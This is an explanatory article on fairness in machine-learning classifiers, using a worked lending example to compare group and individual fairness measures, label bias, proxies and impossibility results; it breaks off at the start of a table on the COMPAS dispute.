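# Fairness in machine learning: methods, measures and the gap between technical definitions and social goals

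## What fairness surveys study and the terms they use

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether models that make decisions about people, or help others make them, treat social groups unequally. The research usually concerns classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes. Most classifiers in this literature give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to hire an applicant, approve a loan or release a detainee. Many compute a score for each person and compare it with a threshold. A training procedure derives the decision rule from records of past cases, so past discrimination in those records can become part of the rule for future cases.

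A protected attribute, which some researchers call a sensitive variable, is a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which unequal treatment is suspect. Deleting the attribute from the data seldom removes the problem, because the data still contain proxies, which are variables that carry information about the attribute, as a postcode may about race. A classifier has a fairness problem when its decisions or mistakes affect the groups defined by a protected attribute unevenly and someone has grounds to object. Anyone with the data can measure the unevenness, but the grounds for objecting are harder to define, and most disputes in the field are about them.

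### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. 500 of the applicants in A and 200 in B would repay a loan. The lender's classifier approves some applications and refuses the rest.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 40 |
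| Would default, refused | 400 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A real lender couldn't fill in the two "refused" rows, because refused applicants have no loan to repay or default on. The example assumes we know whether they would have repaid. Five rates can be calculated from the counts. The "positive class" is the people who would repay, and the "positive decision" is an approval.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
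|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that truly belongs to the positive class | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that receives the positive decision | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate | Among people who truly belong to the positive class, the share given the positive decision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
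| False positive rate | Among people who do not belong to the positive class, the share given the positive decision | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value | Among people given the positive decision, the share who truly belong to the positive class | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |

In this table, the lender approves 20% of applicants in group B and 50% in group A. Applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay. But the false positive rate, the share of applicants who would default but still get a loan, is four times as high in A as in B, though such a loan may not benefit the applicant. Two people can read the table correctly and still disagree about whether the lender is unfair to group B. The table also doesn't explain why fewer people in B would repay. Lower wages or earlier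 refusals of credit could be the reason.

### The dispute over tests after 1964

People compared rates like these, and argued over them, long before machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the argument to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI of the Act barred government agencies that receive federal money, including universities, from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Title VII barred employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating on the same grounds or by religion or sex. Tests for college places and jobs immediately came under suspicion. In 1964 an examiner in Illinois found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant, and that its five-minute screening test did not account for the unequal circumstances of the people who took it. On appeal, the state's Supreme Court found that Myart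 had passed the test, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

Psychologists who studied testing tried to answer with statistics. Robert Guion, writing about employment in 1966, defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of succeeding in a job unequal chances of getting it. He recognized that employers can see who succeeds only after hiring them, so they have to estimate the probability of success beforehand. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, looked at errors of prediction instead. By her definition, a test is biased for a group if the straight line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students together regularly predicts grades that are too high or too low for members of that group. She checked the SAT, the American college admission test, at three state-supported colleges and found little bias. Later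 and larger studies did find some, with the SAT predicting higher grades for black students than they went on to earn.

The public argument continued despite this. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests as soon as it formed in 1969, and in 1974 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, demanded a moratorium on all tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias.

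In the 1970s researchers began to ask when the *use* of a test is fair, and the criteria multiplied. The lender's table shows how far apart they are, if a loan stands in for a college place:

- Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number truly qualified, should be the same in every group. The lender approves 500 people in A, where 500 would repay, and 200 in B, where 200 would repay, so it passes.
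- Nancy Cole's criterion of 1973 was equal true positive rates. The lender passes again, with 80% in both groups. Machine learning researchers arrived at the same criterion in 2016 and named it equal opportunity.
- Linn set out equal positive predictive values in 1973, without recommending them. Another pass.
- Petersen and Novick considered in 1976 a pair of conditions that researchers now call equalized odds: equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. (They wrote the second condition in terms of true negatives, which comes to the same thing.) The lender fails, because its false positive rates are 20% and 5%.
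- Darlington had mentioned in 1971, and then left aside, a "starkly simple" criterion: no correlation at all between a person's group and their score. For a yes-or-no decision that means equal selection rates, and here the lender fails badly.

Darlington also proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership. Machine learning researchers published similar impossibility results more than forty years later. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that some matches between old and new criteria are exact, while others, including those for Darlington's correlations, hold only when the variables follow a normal distribution.

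Research on quantitative definitions of fairness seems to have largely stopped right after March 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* gave a whole issue to the subject. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the competing criteria, because nobody could say when one was preferable to another. The cause is hard to prove, but the participants' own words support this explanation. Petersen and Novick concluded that models built on group parity could legitimize the discrimination their designers wanted to correct. Linn wrote that the models contained hidden values that needed to be discussed openly. In 2001, Cole judged that some thirty years of research had produced neither an unequivocal sign of fairness nor a clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

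Test makers moved to the narrower, more tractable question of whether people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a single test item correctly, regardless of group. They still use that check. Employment policy took a different approach. In 1981 the US Employment Service, without public debate, began ranking each candidate only against members of the same ethnic group. Critics called this race-norming, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed it.

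### The revival and its vocabulary

Hutchinson and Mitchell date the machine learning work on fairness from 2011. The literature grew quickly a few years later. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the debate that followed reached well beyond computer science. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton and Haas (2020) plot papers by year and find a clear rise from 2016 and 2017, though their chart covers only the works they cite and so is a rough guide to the size of the field.

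More papers brought more names for the same few ideas. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" and catalogued the definitions. Usage can vary even within a single work. In one chapter of their preprint, Caton and Haas use "calibration" to mean that people with the same score have the same chance of belonging to the positive class, whatever their group. In a later chapter, they use it to mean that the share of positive predictions equals the share of positive cases. For the lender's yes-or-no decisions, the later definition means approving as many people in each group as would repay, which the lender does. The table contains no scores, so it does not show whether the lender meets the earlier definition. "Calibration" now usually has the earlier, score-based meaning, for which "calibration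 within groups" is the clearer name.

On one matter the surveys do agree, which is how to sort the remedies. They ask at what point somebody intervenes:

- Pre-processing changes the training data before a model learns from them.
- In-processing changes the training itself, often by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the training procedure minimizes.
- Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its outputs, for instance by lowering the score that an applicant from group B needs for a loan.

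Reviews from this year, including *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), still sort the field by where a method intervenes. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), pre-processing works with almost any kind of model, in-processing typically gets the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and post-processing suits systems already in use because it doesn't require retraining them.

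### Caton and Haas's survey and its neighbours

Simon Caton, of University College Dublin, and Christian Haas, then at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, wrote their survey for newcomers who already have a working knowledge of applied machine learning. They worried that machine learning tools had become easy to use while the tools for checking fairness still required an expert. The survey covers only technical approaches, mainly for classifiers with two possible answers. It deals more briefly with regression (predicting a quantity), recommender systems, unsupervised methods such as clustering, and language processing, and it lists free software.

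Caton and Haas distinguish 11 method areas within the three points of intervention. Blinding makes a classifier unaffected by the protected attribute, or in its crudest form just leaves the attribute out. Causal methods map which variables influence which, partly to find proxies. Sampling and subgroup analysis covers choosing the training cases and searching for groups that a model serves badly. Three further areas deal mostly with the training data. Transformation re-expresses the variables so that they reveal less about group membership. Relabelling and perturbation alters recorded outcomes or other values directly. Reweighing leaves every record unchanged but gives some more weight than others.

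Regularization and constraint optimization adds a penalty for unfairness, or a limit on it, to training. In adversarial learning, a second model typically predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output, and the first model is penalized when the prediction is correct. Bandit algorithms learn from one decision to the next, and researchers had only begun to apply them to fairness in 2020. Calibration adjusts scores so that they mean the same thing in every group. Thresholding moves the cut-off between yes and no, sometimes separately for each group.

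These areas overlap a good deal. Reweighing, for example, falls between pre-processing and in-processing. Many of the methods that Caton and Haas describe are hybrids, although as of 2020 they had not found one that combined all three points of intervention.

The preprint closes with four dilemmas. Making a model fairer often makes it less accurate. Researchers can use fairness measures to optimize a model, but no measure can reconcile different ideas of fairness, such as equal treatment of individuals and equal treatment of groups. Technical work on fairness is hard to fit with the social setting, ethics and policy around a model. Fairness methods have also become so specialized that ordinary practitioners cannot keep up, even as machine learning itself gets easier to use.

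The preprint is dated 9 October 2020. The 38-page journal version, *Fairness in Machine Learning* by Caton and Haas (2024), appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*. In a talk of the same title, Caton (2025) drew largely on the journal version, described it as an entry point for newcomers, and still counted 11 kinds of intervention. He also suggested some "mean" questions for supposed experts, including whether they could define fairness, and warned that those who could "might be bluffing".

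In their preprint, Caton and Haas decline to comment on the advantages of particular approaches over others, but say that the field urgently needs a structured review to compare them. In *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2021) examined real applications that had shown bias and listed the sources of that bias. Pessach and Shmueli (2022) came closer to recommending methods in *A Review on Fairness in Machine Learning*, where they compared pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing mechanisms to determine which suits which situation. For *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) gathered 341 publications and examined how researchers test their methods, including the datasets and measures they use, to give practitioners better evidence for choosing among them.

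## Choosing the target, the groups and the protected attributes

Before calculating rates like the lender's, someone has to choose the target, which is what the classifier predicts, and the groups to compare. The label is the value of the target recorded for each past case. The lender's target, repayment, looks obvious, but many projects start with a vaguer goal, such as finding good employees, and people have to replace it with something their data contain.

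### Turning a vague aim into a target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one company did this. One of them spent six months working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media firm. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, known in the trade as "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

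Staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good, but settled on whether a dealer could finance the person. Dealers approve people by different rules, so the task became matching each lead to the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The company had rough credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing. The data scientists therefore tried to predict who scored above 500. Near that cut-off, their models did barely better than random guessing, and the company eventually halted the project.

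Matching would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, but nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. The 500 cut-off would have excluded everyone below it, including people whom some dealers might have financed, though it could also have sent dealers customers they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't think either version of the task is plainly fairer. Nobody at the company debated which was fairer, and the choice depended mostly on which data they had and how much more data would cost. This is a single case, which the researchers picked because the reformulation was easy to see, though they noticed similar dynamics in other projects at the company.

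(Researchers often call a stand-in target a "proxy" too. That is a different use of the word from a postcode that carries information about race.)

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A stand-in target had measurable effects in American health care. Health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, which did not take race as an input, at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and target for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for extra help if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

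The algorithm's target was each patient's medical costs in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who checked calibration within each group, using cost as the outcome, would have found little wrong.

The researchers then found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers that come with poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients may explain the gap. Whatever the reasons, people who receive less care than they need appear healthier than they are when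 health is measured by spending.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation uses the patients' actual health, which no algorithm would know in advance, so it probably overstates what a better target could achieve. A second experiment is more realistic. They trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target:

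| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs from that 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score level.

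The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues then tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Labels that are wrong and labels that are missing

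Using cost to measure need is an example of label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in the recorded outcome. Its main example is the use of arrest as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If the area itself has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model will then improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime.

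Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one using all the available information and the other leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the model with less information identified more of the patients who turned out to have at least three chronic diseases.

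Ordinary testing doesn't reveal label bias, because the test data usually contain the same errors. Suppose the lender records a default after one missed payment in group B but after three in group A, and so marks 40 of B's 160 approved repayers as defaulters. Its positive predictive value for B appears to be 120 of 200, or 60%, against 80% in A. This makes the lender seem too generous to group B when it is actually harsher.

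Selective labels are a different problem, in which outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions. The lender can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a court learns whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only if a judge releases them. Selection rates are unaffected because they require no outcomes, and so is positive predictive value, because it concerns only approved people. But the missing outcomes distort the true positive rate. If the lender counts only approved applicants, every repayer it can see is one it approved, so the rate is 100% in both groups. It would still be 100% if the lender had approved only 10 of B's 200 repayers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap in equal opportunity is always zero when measured only on approved people. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention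 Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent the accuracy and fairness of credit models across all applicants.

The lender could use a second model to predict which refused applicants would have repaid. If the model is correct for A but predicts 140 repayers among B's 800 refused applicants instead of the actual 40, B's true positive rate appears to be 160 of 300, or 53%. The lender then seems to discriminate, although by this measure it doesn't. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion depends on the second model's average error on refused people and on how many people the lender refuses, so the same average error distorts the rate more in a group with more refusals. A lender can get better evidence by approving some people it would normally turn down, at the risk of losing money. The algorithm Valdrighi and colleagues developed encourages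 such approvals, and in partly simulated settings it came close to the fairness of a system with access to every outcome.

### Deciding which groups to compare

Legislators have named many protected attributes. Caton and Haas found that few researchers ask whether other variables, or rare combinations of them, also deserve protection. Caton and Haas leave that decision to the people who use the methods.

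Even with a settled list of protected attributes, researchers must decide how to sort people into groups. Obermeyer's team put every patient who identified as Black in the Black group, including those who also gave another race, and acknowledged that this ruled out studying mixed identities. Sometimes a different attribute suits the problem better. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software that grouped faces by skin type because racial categories change with time and place and people within one category can look very different. Dialect may matter most for software that flags toxic comments.

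Checking attributes one at a time can also hide unequal treatment of people who share a combination of them. Suppose the lender's two groups are the same size, each is half men and half women, and the lender approves every man in A, every woman in B and nobody else. The selection rate is 50% for both groups and for both sexes, although all women in A and all men in B are rejected. Caton and Haas describe this danger as gerrymandering.

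Checking every combination of attributes soon produces small subgroups. B has 200 applicants who would repay. Dividing them by sex and four age bands gives eight subgroups with an average of 25 repayers each, so a single decision changes a subgroup's true positive rate by about four percentage points. Adding another attribute with five values leaves an average of five repayers in each subgroup, too few for a dependable rate.

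### Proxies and blinding

Caton and Haas collected examples of proxies from earlier studies:

| Protected attribute | Possible proxies |
|---|---|
| Gender | Education, income, occupation, working hours, university faculty, felony records, words in a CV or on social media |
| Marital status | Education, income |
| Race | Postcode, felony records, words in a CV or on social media |
| Disability | Results of personality tests |

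A lender has good reason to ask about income, so it can't delete every variable that might be a proxy for a protected attribute. Some variables act as proxies only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, with a browsing history, where the information lies in the whole pattern. A stricter definition, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) traces to the US Federal Reserve, counts a variable as a proxy only if its association with a group is the sole reason it helps to predict the target.

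Blinding is the usual first response to these problems. It can mean leaving out the protected attribute or making decisions independent of it, so that the same share of each group is approved. Caton and Haas distinguish the two and call the second "immunity", but their example conflates them. They describe a lender that applies one cut-off score to four racial groups and say that the loan rate is therefore equal for all. That follows only if the same share of each group scores above the cut-off.

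Suppose the lender deletes each applicant's group from its records, and the only information left is whether the applicant lives in the north or the south of a city. Group A has 800 applicants in the north and 200 in the south, and group B has the reverse. Within each group, where people live is unrelated to whether they repay.

| District | From A | From B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 400 + 40 = 440 (44%) |
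| South | 200 | 800 | 100 + 160 = 260 (26%) |

If the lender requires a 40% chance of repayment, it approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It therefore approves 80% of A and 20% of B without seeing anyone's group. The true positive rates are also 80% and 20%, so a repayer in B is a quarter as likely to be approved as a repayer in A. The district is a proxy even by the strict definition. If the lender deleted the district too, it would have no basis for a decision, and correcting for the district would require the group data it has already discarded.

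Real cases are less extreme, because lenders know more than an address. But the hospital algorithm left out race and still ranked Black patients too low, and several studies in the survey by Caton and Haas found that leaving out the protected attribute reduced accuracy without reducing discrimination. Leaving it out can help when it mainly predicts errors in the labels. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines a lending example in which repayment records favour men because men's conditions are easier. Of the remedies it compares, only leaving gender out and adjusting the outputs to equalize approval rates worked.

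### When group membership is unknown

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them, but many organizations lack this information. Privacy and lending rules restrict what they may collect, and some people prefer not to answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish missing group data from blinding, which means deliberately keeping the data away from a classifier. A lender that blinds its classifier can still use the data for an audit, but one that never had the data must estimate who belongs to each group.

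The city with two districts shows how the estimates can go wrong. The lender originally approved 50% of A and 20% of B, and we assume those rates were the same in both districts. An auditor knows how many people the lender approved in each district and, from a census, how many applicants there belong to each group, but not which group each applicant belongs to.

| What the auditor does | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in points |
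|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| Treats all northerners as A and all southerners as B | 44% | 26% | 18 |
| Assumes A and B fare equally within a district | 40.4% | 29.6% | 10.8 |
| Accepts every possibility that fits the totals | 24% to 64% | 6% to 46% | −22 to 58 |

Guessing each person's group understates the gap here. With the rule that approved only northerners, the same guess would overstate it, giving approval rates of 100% and 0% when the true rates were 80% and 20%. Closing the gap between guessed groups also doesn't necessarily close the real one. If the lender approved 400 people from A in the north, and 200 from each group in the south, both districts would have a 40% approval rate, but A's rate would be 60% and B's 20%. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves more generally that decisions can be independent of an inferred attribute and still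 depend on the true one. Inferring people's race or sex also carries risks. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), which uses proxies to estimate and limit a model's errors, warns that proxies can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and says they should be used only to assess and promote fairness.

The last two rows of the table follow Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025). *Beyond Internal Data* combines a bank's records, which might list savings and occupation, with census data on occupation and ethnicity. An independence assumption gives a single answer, while dropping it gives a range that covers every way of joining the two sources. Across 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true gap in selection rates, but its average width was 57 percentage points. Its midpoint was right on average but typically missed by a good deal in individual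 cases. The independence assumptions did well on the COMPAS data and worse on a census dataset about income.

Even a wide range can sometimes show whether a disparity is large enough to suggest discrimination. On the income data, every value in the range put the ratio of the two groups' selection rates below 0.8, the level at which American employment regulators begin to suspect discrimination. To compute the ranges, Ramineni and colleagues had to reduce each dataset to three yes-or-no variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. They also estimated only selection rates. To estimate true positive rates, a bank would also need to know who repaid, which it knows only for the people it approved.

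## Choosing a measure of fairness when the measures conflict

Once the lender has chosen a target and the groups to compare, it has to decide which rates should be equal across the groups. It can't make them all equal, because 50% of applicants in group A would repay and 20% in group B would. With base rates that far apart, equalizing one rate usually widens the gap in another.

### Three criteria for comparing groups

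Most measures that compare groups belong to one of three families, which Caton and Haas define using three variables. R is the classifier's output, either a score or a yes or no. S is the person's group, and Y is the person's true class. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

- Independence (R ⊥ S): knowing someone's output gives no clue to their group. Whether people would repay doesn't come into it.
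- Separation (R ⊥ S | Y): among people of the same true class, the output gives no clue to the group. Repayers in A and B receive the same spread of scores, and so do defaulters.
- Sufficiency (Y ⊥ S | R): among people with the same output, the group gives no clue to the true class. A lender that knows an applicant's score would learn nothing more about repayment from the applicant's group.

For yes-or-no decisions, each criterion becomes a comparison of rates from the lender's table.

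| Criterion | Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Statistical parity | Selection rate | 50% | 20% | No |
| Separation | Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Separation | Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% | No |
| Sufficiency | Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | Yes |
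| Sufficiency | Conditional use accuracy equality | Positive predictive value, and the share of refused people who would default | 80% and 80% | 80% and 95% | No |

The lender meets one of the two conditions for separation and one of the two for sufficiency. Repayers have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but defaulters don't. Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, but 20% of the people refused in A would have repaid, compared with 5% in B.

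Statistical parity can also be measured as a ratio, called the disparate impact ratio, by dividing the disadvantaged group's selection rate by the other group's. The lender's ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, which is half the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators begin to suspect discrimination. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) also lists conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates only among people who match on "legitimate" factors. If income is considered legitimate, the lender compares people with similar incomes, so the measure doesn't detect a gap that arises entirely through income.

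Calibration within groups is sufficiency applied to scores. A stricter version, which Caton and Haas call "well calibration", also requires the share of applicants who repay to equal their score, so 70% of those who score 0.7 repay.

Their preprint is unreliable on this point. Besides the two meanings of "calibration" already described, a short list just before the formulas defines it as keeping false positive rates similar across groups. That is a condition of separation, and it contradicts the formula two pages later. In his 2025 talk, Caton put calibration under sufficiency, which matches the formula. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* contains a similar mistake, giving the formula for equal opportunity as the one for predictive parity. Anyone who takes a measure from a survey should first work it through on a small table of counts.

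### Measures that compare individuals

Statistical parity has a loophole because a lender can satisfy it by choosing applicants from one group at random. Suppose the lender keeps its 500 approvals in A and picks 500 people from B by drawing lots. Both selection rates are now 50%. But only about 100 of the people picked from B would repay, and the chance of a loan for someone in B who would repay falls from 80% to 50%.

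Cynthia Dwork and colleagues raised this kind of case in 2012, and proposed individual fairness as the remedy: people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. In symbols, for any two applicants x and x′,

D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ λ × d(x, x′)

Here h(x) is the applicant's score or chance of approval, d is the distance between two applicants, D is the distance between their outputs, and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, applicants who are 0.05 apart can differ in their chance of approval by at most five percentage points. A hard cut-off violates this condition, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it get chances of 0 and 1. The condition therefore suits scores, or decisions with some randomness near the cut-off.

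The difficult part is setting d, the distance between two applicants, for every pair, using only what matters for the loan. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, notes that Dwork and her colleagues acknowledged this problem and left the distances to policymakers, perhaps with broader agreement in society. Even a complete list of distances between past applicants wouldn't show how to place new ones. Later researchers tried to learn the distances from the data, for instance by sorting people into clusters, or from a panel that judged pairs of candidates. Others dropped distances and asked only that a less qualified person never be favoured over a more qualified one, but that requires knowing each person's true chance of success, which nobody observes.

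Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. Under this measure, a decision is fair to an applicant if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group. The test relies on a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved background factors. A lender, for example, first uses the equations to infer an applicant's background factors from their record. It then changes the group, recalculates everything the group influences, and runs the classifier on the new record to check that the chance of approval is the same.

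*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* gives a simpler version of Kusner's definition that changes the group and leaves the rest of the record alone. Any classifier that doesn't use the group passes automatically. The lender that approved everyone in the north of the city and nobody in the south would pass, although it approved 80% of A and 20% of B. Kusner's definition also recalculates the parts of the record that the group affects. If belonging to group B makes people more likely to live in the south, a southerner from B might have lived in the north as a member of A, so the lender fails.

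So whether a decision counts as fair depends on the causal model, and the records usually can't show which model is right. Caton and Haas note that the background knowledge these models need is often unavailable. Bian and You point out that counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the protected attribute as illegitimate, though other researchers have proposed versions that block only some causal paths. Bian and You also note that the measure ignores accuracy, so a lender that refuses every applicant would satisfy it.

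### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Some conflicts between group measures follow from arithmetic alone. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier approves TPR × p × N people who would repay and FPR × (1 − p) × N who would default, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. By the definition of positive predictive value (PPV), the ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

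FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, so if the lender's true positive rates and predictive values are equal across groups, its false positive rate in A must be four times the rate in B.

To equalize false positive rates, the lender must give up either equal positive predictive values or equal true positive rates. It could keep both true positive rates at 80% and let B's false positive rate rise to 20%, matching A's. It would then approve 160 defaulters and 160 repayers in B, and B's positive predictive value would fall to 50%. Or it could keep both predictive values at 80% and cut A's false positive rate to 5%, matching B's. It could then approve only 25 defaulters and 100 repayers in A, and A's true positive rate would fall to 20%. It can't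 raise B's false positive rate to 20% and keep B's predictive value at 80%, because it would have to approve 640 repayers in B, which has only 200.

One way to avoid the conflict without equal base rates is for the lender to approve no defaulters, which makes PPV 1 and the false positive rate zero in both groups. But unless it also approves every repayer, the people it refuses in A will still be more likely to repay than those it refuses in B.

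Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with one constraint on errors, such as equal false negative rates, but not with more than one. The lender's yes-or-no decisions satisfy the equivalent combination, since equal true positive rates mean equal false negative rates.

Statistical parity and equalized odds also conflict. A group's selection rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the share of the group who would repay. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, the lender would approve 50% of A and 32% of B. Under equalized odds, the selection rates can match only if the base rates do, or if TPR equals FPR, which means that repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) illustrate the second case in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*.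 Their imaginary bank receives 6,000 mortgage applications from experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom would. At one setting, its classifier selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in both groups, which satisfies both measures but identifies repayers no better than random selection would.

Statistical parity and full sufficiency also conflict. If a lender approves the same share of each group, and approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group, as do refused applicants, then the groups must have the same overall repayment rate.

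Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only when the available data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is the strict version of calibration within groups. The second, "balance" for the positive class, requires people who truly belong to that class to have the same average score in both groups. The third, "balance" for the negative class, requires the same for people who truly belong to the negative class.

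*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains that calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters. Then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). This gives y = 1 − x in group A and y = (1 − x)/4 in group B. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, and both equations hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

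Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, so settling for approximate fairness doesn't help much. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a loan officer or by software. Even when base rates are equal, the solution that always works is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for choosing among them.

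The theorem is about average scores, however, and a lender can satisfy calibration in its scores and equalized odds in its decisions. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* points this out, and the lender's applicants can illustrate it:

| Group | Score | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 400 | 100 |
| A | 0.20 | 100 | 400 |
| B | 0.50 | 160 | 160 |
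| B | 0.06 | 40 | 640 |

Each score equals, to two decimal places, the share of applicants with that score who would repay, so the scores are calibrated. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.4, both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The conflict appears in two other measures. Repayers' scores average 0.68 in A and 0.41 in B, and 80% of approved applicants repay in A, compared with 50% in B. The lender equalizes the true and false positive rates by grouping 120 of B's defaulters with the better risks, although its original classifier could distinguish them.

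### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of a public argument about COMPAS scores. In 2016 ProPublica examined the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The "positive" label is the harmful one here, so a false positive is someone the tool marked as risky who wasn't arrested again.

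| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
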